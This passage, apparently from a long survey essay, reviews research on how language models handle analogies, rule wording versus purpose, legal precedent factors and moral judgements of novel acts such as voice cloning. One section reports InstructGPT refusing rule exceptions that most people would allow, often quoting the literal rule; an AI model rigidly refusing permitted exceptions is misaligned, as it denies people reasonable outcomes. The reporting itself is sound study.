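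The experiment used only two pairs of cases and one model that is now old. The published version, *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, calls the study exploratory and reports the same trade-off.

If a current model had the same weakness, it might compare a voicemail in a cloned voice with a comedian's radio impression, and then miss the deception even if it reasoned carefully from there. The wording of the question matters too, because a user who asks whether taking game gold is like theft has already supplied the source, as the researchers did with their hint. A model that accepts nearly every source it is given would agree with that user, and just as readily with another who suggested trespass.

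### Mapping with scrambled alphabets

Researchers often test mapping with strings of letters, which carry almost no meaning that could mislead a model. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *lmn* should change to *lmo*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on letter-string puzzles and several other kinds of analogy, and found that it matched or beat people on many of them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model was relying on familiar text. In work that includes *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they changed the puzzles, for example by reordering the alphabet. People still did well with the new alphabets, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. Webb and colleagues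 replied in 2025 that a model did better on scrambled alphabets when it could run code to count positions.

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave newer models the same kind of test. The problems used one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or repairing a wrong letter. Each model attempted 600 problems with neighbouring letters and 600 in which the sequence skipped every second letter.

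| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study on the version that skips letters. The criticism that models can only handle the ordinary alphabet no longer applies to the best of them. The weaker models did unexpectedly badly on some problems. When the alphabet skipped letters, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the faulty sequences, although it did better than people overall, and Kimi-K3 repaired 48%. GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning, scoring 89.33% with neighbouring letters at its low-effort setting, about ten points below its best.

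Long and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability. Each puzzle includes the source case and the order of the alphabet, and has exactly one right answer. Someone who asks about a cloned voice gives the model no source case or fixed ordering, and the model has to decide which relations matter. Still, given GPT-5.4's result, an inability to carry a relation from one set of objects to another is unlikely to be why the strongest models fail on novel acts.

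Models have more trouble when the two cases come from very different domains. *ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, October 2026) introduced puzzles that require a solver to turn a real object or physical phenomenon into a pattern of changes on a grid. A range of language models did distinctly worse on them than people.

### Mapping when the wording misleads

Stories are closer to moral cases than letter strings are, because they have people, motives and consequences. Their wording can also suggest a false match. Researchers call an analogy *near* when the two stories share a setting or characters as well as a structure, and *far* when they share only the structure. A near distractor is a story that looks like the source story but has a different structure.

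In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen models to rank stories by how analogous they were to a source story. GPT-4 did best on one set of stories, with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o did best on another, with 46.4%. The models gave too much weight to characters and settings and too little to the relations that connect events.

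In earlier tests that Petersen and colleagues review, GPT-4 came close to human performance when the right answer was a near analogy. Models did worst when the right answer was a far analogy and the wrong answer looked like the source. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* that scores on far analogies often fell below chance. Guessing would produce scores around chance, so lower scores suggest that surface similarity led the models to choose the wrong story.

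Newer models do much better on stories of this kind. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested models on short narratives that people had written to illustrate proverbs in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. Two stories counted as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb, whatever their characters and setting. Given a source story and 20 candidates, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one in about 89% of comparisons. Two small open models from Meta's Llama 3 family did so in 49% and 45%, no better than chance. The overall score combines near and far analogies, so it is unclear how many of the stronger models' errors came from misleading wording.

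Wording can lead a model to map a novel act incorrectly even when it has found a good source. For example, stealing game gold from a player can be compared to stealing a library book from a borrower. The library corresponds to the game company, which owns the thing, and the borrower corresponds to the player, who had the use of it and lost it. A model that followed the wording might look for the "owner" in each case, find in the terms of service that the company owns the gold, and observe that the company has lost nothing. It would then conclude that nobody stole anything, because it had treated the company as the potential victim instead of the player.

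### What the activations contain

A model that gives a wrong answer may have missed the analogy, or detected it and failed to use it. To find out which, some researchers examine the model's internal processing. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every *token* (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from the activations, such as whether two stories are analogous. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

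*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 360 source stories. For each source story, the models chose between an analogous story that had few words in common with it and a distractor that shared many of its nouns. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the analogous story both times. Gemma-2-9B got 61% of the questions right, Qwen2.5-14B 55% and Llama-2-13B 42%. Random guessing would get 25%.

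Lee and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's activations to separate analogous pairs from pairs that merely shared words. In the early layers, its accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, around the middle of the model. The probe had learned from labelled examples and judged one pair at a time, so its score is not directly comparable with the model's 55%. Still, the result shows that the activations contained more information about which pairs were analogous than the model's answers alone would suggest.

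The researchers also measured how well the parts of two stories corresponded. For each token in the source story, they found the token in the other story with the most similar activations, then checked whether the match also held in reverse. Their *mutual alignment score* is the number of two-way matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" in one story matched "air" in the other, and "house" matched "lungs", though neither pair looks alike.

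When Qwen answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers, and the analogous story had only a slight advantage in the middle ones. In those failures, the model seems to have weakly represented the right match partway through, but the wording then had more influence. These correlations do not establish that poor alignment caused the errors.

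A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues did intervene in the models, using word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They first checked that each model knew both facts, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. In some of the analogies a model got wrong, they then replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the errors, which suggests the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair.

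For the errors that remained, the researchers copied activations from the second term, here "Jane Austen", into the position of the linking word "as". That corrected another 26% to 38% of them. The relation was apparently present in the model but had not reached the position where it was needed. People usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have spotted it, and their main difficulty is spotting it. The researchers reported only the most successful choice of layers for each model, so these figures are the method's best results. Between 38% and 50% of the original errors remained after both repairs.

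### When a match does not reach the answer

McGovern and colleagues compared probes and answers directly and found a very large gap on one task and none on another. They measured this with *mean average precision*, which equals 1 when a model ranks every true match above all the other candidates.

One task was to find parallel phrases, such as "health might be wounded, life might die", in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. A probe on a small Llama model scored 0.93. When the researchers instead prompted the same kind of model to find the parallels, it scored 0.18. They conclude that the model had information about rhetorical structure that it could not use to follow the instruction.

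Some of the gap between the probe and the prompted model may reflect different evidence rather than a failure to express what the model had represented. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and in one of the paper's checks, a simple method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe used activations from the whole sermon, which could carry information about position, while the prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove that clue. Knowing the distance was not essential, though, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 from the prompts alone.

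On the proverb stories, which are much more like moral cases, the small Llama model scored about 0.35 with both a probe and a prompt, so it seems to have represented the analogies poorly to begin with. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted, but McGovern and colleagues could not probe these closed models. It is still unknown whether the strongest models form good matches that never reach their answers.

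A model's activations might represent stolen game gold as similar to a stolen library book even when its answer dismisses the gold as mere data. Someone who read only the answer would conclude that the model had missed the analogy. Although the user would still have received the wrong answer, a different prompt might lead the model to use the analogy, so a classification from a single prompt would be weak evidence of what the model can do.

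### Stating the relations first

Rewording stories before matching them can make the match depend less on their original wording. Khojasteh and colleagues built a system called YARN, in which a language model breaks each story into events and describes them in more general terms. A separate program then pairs the two stories' events one to one, scores the pairs, and picks the story with the best overall match.

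In one example, a man named Johnny has too many projects and short deadlines, keeps working hard, and gets a raise. YARN labels the projects and deadlines "struggle", the hard work "effort" and the raise "gain". Johnny's story can then match one about someone recovering from the end of a relationship, even though that story isn't set in an office. These general descriptions consistently improved performance, and YARN did as well as or better than language models that compared the stories directly. It still had trouble choosing the right level of generality and handling causes that a story left unstated.

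The same method could in principle help with novel acts, but an event can have several accurate general descriptions. Khojasteh and colleagues give the example of a couple's second anniversary, which could count as "planning" on its own but as "success" after a series of hardships. Likewise, someone who empties another person's game account has used that person's login without permission, which points to hacking, and has gained something valuable that the other person lost, which points to theft. Whoever writes the general description largely chooses the classification before the matching starts. The Court of Appeal made such a choice in *Lakeman* when it described the property as gold instead of code.

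## How models apply rules and precedents to cases nobody foresaw

Legal systems limit this freedom to redescribe a case in two ways. Written rules specify which features count, and precedent requires judges to decide new cases consistently with old ones. Both are hard to apply when a case has features nobody foresaw, and researchers have tested how language models handle each.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

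Suppose the owner of a flat forbids shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots breaks the rule's wording and defeats its purpose, and a guest with clean bare feet does neither. It is harder to judge a guest in brand-new shoes, who breaks the wording but leaves the floor clean, or one with filthy bare feet, who follows the wording but dirties the floor. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses this example to introduce earlier experiments, which found that people weigh both wording and purpose when they judge whether someone broke a rule.

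Novel acts are often harder to classify because they fall within a rule's purpose but outside its wording, or the reverse. When German judges considered a person who had tapped an electric line in 1899, the power company had lost something valuable, but the theft law covered only things, and the judges did not count electricity as a thing. Conversely, a ban on calls in an artificial voice, read literally, could cover a patient who has lost her voice and phones a neighbour with a synthetic copy of it, though nobody passed the law to stop such calls.

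Following a rule's purpose is not always better than following its wording. The German judges kept to the wording so that people could know in advance what was criminal, which is hardly a concern when a host complains about dirty feet.

### An early test with exceptions

In 2022, language models mostly applied rules according to their wording. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested them on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short invented cases about three rules. Two were familiar rules against jumping a queue and interfering with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, which banned "cannonball" jumps into the pool at a summer camp. The camp banned them in some cases to protect children's artwork from splashes, and in others to spare the art class the noise.

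People made exceptions selectively. When a diabetic customer urgently needed sugar, 88% of respondents said she could order without queuing, but only 5% would let a traveller skip a queue because their flight left in three hours. When the camp was concerned about noise, 70% would let a child jump into the pool to escape a bee. When it was concerned about the artwork, only 32% made an exception for a small child who jumped quietly but made a big splash.

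The models had to predict whether most people would allow each exception. About 98% of the errors made by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, were refusals of exceptions that most people would allow. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It sometimes banned cannonballs even when there was no art class to disturb.

Jin and colleagues then asked the model about the rule's purpose, and about who would gain or lose, before asking for its judgement. This raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 53.94% to 64.47%, the best of any model they tested. Random guessing scored about 49%. Accuracy rose only from 64.36% to 66.05%, and a model that never allowed an exception would have been right 60.81% of the time. The questions made the model less rigid, but it still often allowed the wrong exceptions.

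### New vignettes for old rules

Later models agreed with people much more closely on vignettes about rule-breaking. But the vignettes were already online, so the models might have seen them, along with the results, in training. Nunes and colleagues compare this to an exam that repeats the homework questions, where a student could do well by understanding the material or by remembering the answers.

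They therefore wrote new vignettes to match the old ones. These covered four rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The restaurant vignettes show how closely the two sets correspond.

| What the visitor does | Original vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording and defeats the purpose | Brings an unruly dog | Brings a noisy dog |
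| Breaks only the wording | Brings a well-trained guide dog | Brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Defeats only the purpose | Brings a naughty monkey | Brings a squawking parrot |
| Does neither | Has dinner with colleagues | Has lunch with a friend |

The researchers gave the vignettes to 115 people and to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. They ran each model 240 times. Each person and each model run rated 16 vignettes, either all old or all new, on a seven-point scale of agreement with the claim that the person in the story broke the rule. All four models had training cutoffs of May 2024 or earlier, before the new vignettes were online.

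A rule's wording and its purpose both strongly affected every model's ratings, on the new vignettes as well as the old, so the models could not have been just repeating published answers. People gave slightly less weight to wording on the new vignettes, where breaking it raised their ratings by about 2.8 points instead of 3.1. This shift was very small, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings, but all four models shifted in the same direction. The researchers had expected the two sets to be equivalent and could not say what differed between them, so nobody could have taught the models to respond to the difference.

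The new vignettes described familiar kinds of act in new words. Each had a close counterpart in the old set, so a model that had learned how people treat the monkey case could probably work out the parrot case. A restaurant owner could foresee someone bringing either animal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models can apply a familiar rule to a new description, but weaker evidence of how they handle acts that the rule's author could not have imagined.

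Nunes and colleagues next tested four newer and smaller models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini, changing the instructions and reversing the rating scale. The models' average ratings still tracked people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91 across these variations (1 would be a perfect match). The new vignettes were online by then, so this test could check whether the agreement held under different prompts but couldn't rule out that the models had memorised the answers.

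### Agreeing with people and applying a rule well

Human judgements also depend on conditions that have nothing to do with the case. In an earlier experiment, people relied more on a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds and more on its wording when they had to wait 15 seconds. Nunes and colleagues told models that they were under the same time constraints. The instruction did not change how much computation a model could use, because the model answered with a single number either way. A model that simply applied the rule should have ignored the instruction.

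GPT-4o and Llama ignored it. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers in the same direction as people, while the other models' changes only partly resembled the human pattern or ran against it. The models that best matched people in this experiment were responding to something irrelevant, so high agreement with human answers can include agreement with answers people gave in haste.

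The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found no detectable change in how most of them applied the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to wording as its effort increased. Everyday rules like these may need little deliberation, just as most people can judge the case of the guest in new shoes without working through an argument.

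The models' ratings varied much less than people's. The standard deviation of the ratings for each vignette averaged 1.16 points for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the four original models, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Some models gave exactly the same rating to a vignette every time.

The newer models' answers also varied less than people's, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's *temperature* to match the human spread as closely as possible. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Asking one model the same question 240 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 240 people, and when a vignette divides people, the model's repeated answers can make the question look settled.

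### When the dispute is about one word

When an act is novel, people often disagree about whether a word in the rule covers the new thing, as they did over "artificial" voices and stolen "goods". The restaurant vignettes didn't raise this problem, because everyone who read them knew what a dog was.

*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reviews experiments on this kind of question. In one example, taken from a real American insurance case, a contractor is insured against injury claims arising from his "landscaping" work. He sets a trampoline into the ground in a family's garden, and the daughter later hurts herself on it. Researchers ask the model whether ordinary speakers of English would call the job landscaping. Some American judges have already suggested asking chatbots such questions, reasoning that the output of a model trained on so much text must reflect how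 people use words.

According to Schneider and Anastasopoulos, the strongest models' answers correlate somewhat with people's and depend less on how the question is phrased than smaller models' answers do. But these models sometimes give implausible answers when forced to choose yes or no. The reviewers suggest using a model to produce arguments for both sides for a human judge to evaluate. This is a more modest role than predicting what most people would say, and it suits borderline words better because there may be no majority view to predict.

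### Following and distinguishing a precedent

When a rule's wording doesn't settle a new case, courts in common-law countries compare it with decided ones. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have described such comparisons using *factors*, which are recurring patterns of fact that favour one side. The CATO catalogue lists 26 factors for American trade secret disputes. For instance, it favours the plaintiff if the company took security measures, and the defendant if the company disclosed the secret at a public event.

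This example is adapted from *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026). Company A sued a former employee for stealing its trade secrets and lost because it had taken no security measures. Company B now brings a similar claim against its own former employee. It took no security measures either, and it has no facts in its favor that Company A lacked. The employee can ask the court to *follow* the decision against Company A.

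Company C also took no security measures, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. This fact favours the company and had no counterpart in Company A's case, so Company C can try to *distinguish* the precedent by arguing that the cases differ in a way that justifies a different result. Company C had also waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this difference favours the employee, so it gives the court no reason to depart from a precedent in which the employee won.

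Zhang and colleagues call a distinction between two cases *significant* if one side can *emphasise* it and the other cannot *downplay* it. In CATO, factors support broader legal concerns, such as whether the employee had notice that the information was confidential. Company C can emphasise its employee's knowledge because no fact in Company A's case supported that concern. The employee could downplay the difference if another fact in Company A's case, such as a signed confidentiality agreement, had supported the same concern. Company A would then have lost even though its employee had notice, so notice alone would be a poor reason for Company C to win.

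Many judges reason in roughly this way without using these terms. The English appeal judges, for example, distinguished game gold from exam questions because the player lost the gold.

### Finding differences and judging their importance

Zhang and colleagues turned this method into three tasks with 253 problems each. In the easiest task, a model listed every distinction between two cases. In the next, it judged whether one distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. In the hardest, it had to find all the significant distinctions between two cases. Each invented case contained four factors. For the two harder tasks, the models also received the definitions and a diagram linking factors to legal concerns. A computer program worked out the correct answers.

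All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. Their accuracy then fell sharply.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions | Average reasoning tokens on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 7,025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 7,019 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.66% | 33.99% | 15,678 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 3,943 |
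| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 15,262 |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30.04% | 0.00% | none |

In the hardest task, one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight ways. If GPT-5 had judged each of eight distinctions with the 92% accuracy it achieved on single ones, it would have got about half of the complete answers right, but it got less than a quarter. It seems to have had trouble tracking many linked judgements at once.

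In one such error, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified that the two companies' products were identical in the new case but not in the precedent, and wrongly classified this difference as significant. It had missed that the defendant in the precedent used invasive techniques to get the information. That fact supported the same legal issue, so the other side could have used it to downplay the difference.

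The paper's title refers to the finding that models usually reasoned for longer when they got an answer wrong. On the task with a single distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception in both of the harder tasks, where it used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers. The pattern does not establish that long reasoning causes mistakes, because harder problems probably produce both more reasoning and more errors.

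The two versions of Qwen3 are better evidence about whether reasoning helps. The version that reasoned before answering scored 78.66% on single distinctions, against 30.04% for the version that did not, and it was also the best model on the hardest task. But longer reasoning did not guarantee a high score. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for almost as long on the hardest task and had the lowest score of any reasoning model. Reasoning seems to help much more with judging precedents by explicit rules than with deciding whether a guest in new shoes has broken a house rule.

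The newest model in the experiment was GPT-5, from August 2025. Later models do very well on other self-contained puzzles, such as the scrambled alphabets, so these percentages probably underestimate what current models can do.

The researchers had already translated each case into factors, so the models did not have to. This is another limitation, and a newer model would not remove it. The translation is often the hard part when an act is novel. Suppose a company trains an AI system on a rival's published outputs until the system reproduces the rival's secret method. Someone could call this reverse engineering, which favours the defendant in CATO, or an invasive technique, which favours the plaintiff.

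### Do the activations track the legal criterion?

To choose between those labels, a model has to recognise a factor in an ordinary description of events. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of this in the activations of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used AI models to write and label thousands of short passages about trade-secret disputes. Most passages expressed one of the 26 factors, though some expressed related factors too, and 901 expressed none. In a blind check of 220 passages, human judgements matched the labels on 217.

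The researchers then trained probes to detect each factor from the activations. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every factor scored at least 0.998 in every model.

They also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In each model, the best single feature for a factor scored about 0.95 on average, while sets of five randomly chosen features scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A single feature therefore contained much of the information about a factor.

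But a much simpler program that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words also separated the passages almost perfectly. Several passages about poor security, for example, mention a shared drive with no access controls. A probe could succeed by detecting that phrase, so its near-perfect scores don't establish that the model represented whether the company protected its secrets.

At least some of the features seem to track a topic more than a legal criterion. CATO distinguishes information that someone *could* obtain by reverse engineering from information that the defendant *did* obtain that way, but in Qwen3-1.7B the same feature was the best single indicator of both. A lawyer needs to keep the two apart, because a defendant who stole a design may still argue that anyone could have worked it out from the product. Even so, the model's complete activations may contain the difference.

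Zhang and Ashley propose testing with passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the company suing takes the security measures. A signal that tracks the criterion should then disappear, even though the passage still mentions passwords and locked doors. They also propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers depend on it. Until someone runs such tests, these results are weak evidence that the models recognise what makes a factor legally relevant.

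### Guiding models with decided cases

Developers could also use precedent to shape a model's behaviour. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that because written principles such as "be fair" leave so much to the model's interpretation, developers should add decided cases to show the model how people want it to apply the principles in particular situations.

Caputo builds on a project at the University of Washington. Researchers there collected legal questions from an online forum and wrote several possible AI responses to each, ranging from a warning to specific advice. Legal experts said which responses they preferred and what would have changed their minds. For example, one person wanted a legal strategy for a mobile game company, and the experts might have answered differently if many of the players were children. A language model then produced variations of each case,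 such as by changing a person's age, and members of the public judged the AI's responses to them. The collection would work like a body of precedent. The team had not yet trained a model on the collection when Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024, but he has since begun working with them.

Caputo wants to combine the two methods. People would first choose general principles, and a model would generate borderline cases for them to decide. When people who had chosen different principles still agreed about a case, the model could treat that decision as a fixed point, as courts do when judges agree on a result for different reasons. This suits novel acts well because people who disagree about whether a voice clone violates property or privacy may still agree that nobody should use one to empty a pensioner's bank account.

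Caputo also wants some principles to rank above others. Without a ranking, a model trained on majority decisions could ignore minorities' interests, and it would have no guidance when two principles conflict.

The main objection is that a list of decided cases is not enough to determine which similarities and differences matter, since any two cases have countless numbers of both. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. From the act alone, the boy cannot tell which parts of it to copy. Cass Sunstein, whose account of legal analogy inspired the Washington project, raises the objection himself and accepts that analogies depend on a standard of relevance that must come from outside them.

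Sunstein replies that the same problem is worse for general principles. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes appealed to the public welfare to uphold a woman's forced sterilisation. A principle that broad can justify almost anything, and Sunstein thinks Holmes would have had less freedom if he had tested it against more specific principles and the full range of related cases. On this view, people should trust their firm judgements about particular cases more than any theory, and revise both until they fit together. Standards of relevance would develop gradually from that process. Sunstein later conceded that choosing between competing analogies still requires some theory.

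Caputo proposes letting the public debate the standards as well as the cases. People would give reasons for treating two cases alike, and could correct a model that had generalized wrongly, much as a legislature can override a court by passing a new law. He also objects to letting experts decide which features to vary, because they may leave out considerations that matter to other people.

The experiments on rules and factors partly support each side. Models' judgments about what matters in everyday rules already largely match people's, so a collection of cases would not have to teach them everything. But when Zhang and colleagues gave models an explicit standard of relevance, the models still usually failed to apply it to a whole pair of cases. A model with that weakness could learn from hundreds of precedents and still treat an unimportant difference as decisive.

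Varying one feature at a time is a practical answer to Hart's problem. If people change their decision when only a player's age changes, then age matters. But the method can reveal only the features that someone thinks to vary. A collection of theft cases from 1850 would probably have varied the value of the goods, who owned them and what the thief intended. It is unlikely to have varied whether the owner still had the goods afterwards, because stealing a physical object deprives the owner of it. That feature became important once people could copy valuable things without removing them. Caputo proposes having a language model generate a wider range of cases than experts would think of, which might include some where the owner keeps the goods. People would then have to judge a kind of theft they had never encountered, and their answers might change once it became common.

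## Which details change a model's moral judgement

Researchers also change one detail at a time to find out what a model's judgement depends on. A principled judgement should depend on what makes an act wrong, not on details such as the weather. The experiments so far have used everyday conflicts, classic dilemmas and short descriptions of ordinary acts. They were not designed to test voice cloning, sexual deepfakes or the theft of virtual goods, and most recorded verdicts rather than classifications. They can still show whether a model's judgements depend on the relevant details, as good classifications also must.

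### Delphi and situations it had not seen

Delphi, a language model that researchers in Seattle first described in 2021, was an early system of this kind. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, as they explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Most of the judgements came from educated, white American crowdworkers. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

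Delphi gave the same judgement as people on 92.8% of the Norm Bank situations held out of its training data. GPT-3 matched people's judgements on 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included examples, and GPT-4 matched them on 79.5% without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on other judgements from Norm Bank.

To test Delphi, researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. "Ignoring a phone call", for example, became ignoring a call from your parents, and then from parents who abandoned you. The added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases. Delphi also did better when its training included this kind of context. A version trained on phrases like "speaking loudly in a library" as well as "speaking" scored 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for a version trained only on the simpler kind,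 which had a training set seven times larger.

These situations combined familiar parts in new ways. Bears, children and rescues all appear in ordinary talk about right and wrong, but few people had discussed cloning a stranger's voice when crowdworkers wrote the judgements in Norm Bank. Delphi was also less reliable on odd combinations, such as Jiang and colleagues' example of committing genocide to create jobs, where people easily see that the harm outweighs the benefit.

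A hybrid version of the system, built to correct such mistakes, broke an act into parts, compared them with ten general rules such as "do not kill", and looked for the judgement that left the fewest contradictions. This is close to classification, because the system had to find an established wrong in the description. It did this partly by picking out morally important terms, which is easier when the description mentions killing than when it mentions a voice model and an audio file.

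Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's judgements. In a test of about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi rejected 1.3%. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it rejected 0.2%. The difference may have been reasonable, since the original wording can be read as a claim about how the world is.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports criticism that Delphi was trained on the judgements of people who were too alike, and that its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgement when it had only learned to predict what those people thought.

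### Likeness to the training cases

A model may judge an unseen case correctly because it has learned which details matter, or because the case resembles one from its training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that resemblance explains most of models' success on unseen cases.

In one of their tasks, the model had to classify a situation by its *moral foundation*, meaning the broad concern it raises, such as fairness or respect for authority. Situations that look very different can share a foundation. For example, the dataset assigns both "kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" to the subversion of authority.

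The researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, on such labels. It did much worse on new situations than on its training examples. They then simplified the labels to two groups and increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy on new situations did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on the other, whereas the same model kept getting better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

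The labels may be part of the problem. Many people would call it cruel to throw a child out of his own party before they mentioned authority, and a model cannot learn to predict a label that people would assign inconsistently, even with more data.

Liu and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to judge situations. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of training situations by how similar the model's activations were to those for the new one, giving more weight to situations the model had learned well. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each training situation's judgement as an answer to the new situation. In at least 97% of new situations, judgements from the higher-ranked half of the sample were more probable on average than those from the lower-ranked half.

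This shows that the models treated similar cases alike, as a good judge would, but not which kind of similarity they used, because activations can represent structural similarity as well as shared words. A version that named the moral foundation before judging gives the researchers' view stronger support. Mistral's judgements then overlapped much more with the human ones, and the word-overlap score rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on one dataset. Yet in most settings, the training situations most similar to the new one were no more likely to share its foundation than before. The models seem to have used the extra label without regrouping cases by foundation.

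### Irrelevant details

In older psychology experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute some of this research. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether irrelevant details affect language models too. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They put a text before a moral question and joined the two with "Later", so that the incident had no bearing on the answer.

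In one test, models chose between two actions. In the clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, only one action followed common moral rules. In another test, models judged 500 situations from Norm Bank as good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the rule-following action in the first test and to the verdict "wrong" in the second.

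| Model | Rule-following action: no added text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text | Verdict "wrong": no added text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |

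Shaw and colleagues report shifts of 30% or more even in clear-cut cases, but that figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Most of its drop happened when the added text was neutral, so any extra text seems to have confused it. The other three models hardly changed in these cases. In ambiguous cases, where both actions broke a moral rule, added text moved all four models' probabilities by between 10 and 21 percentage points on average.

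The Norm Bank results are more worrying because an unpleasant text made all four models, including GPT-4.1, the strongest, far more likely to call someone else's behaviour wrong. Neutral texts had much smaller effects. A model with this weakness might judge a novel act more harshly if the user complained about a horrible day before asking about it. However, the models had to answer with a single option, without reasoning first.

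The obvious remedies did not work reliably. When the researchers told models to ignore irrelevant context, the effect grew in two of them. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before choosing made little difference in clear-cut cases. In one reasoning trace, it inferred that the user might be in a bad mood after dealing with an unclean roommate, then predicted what a person in that mood would do rather than what they should do. The test question was "Which of the following would you do?", which invites that reading.

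### Who tells the story and how the question is put

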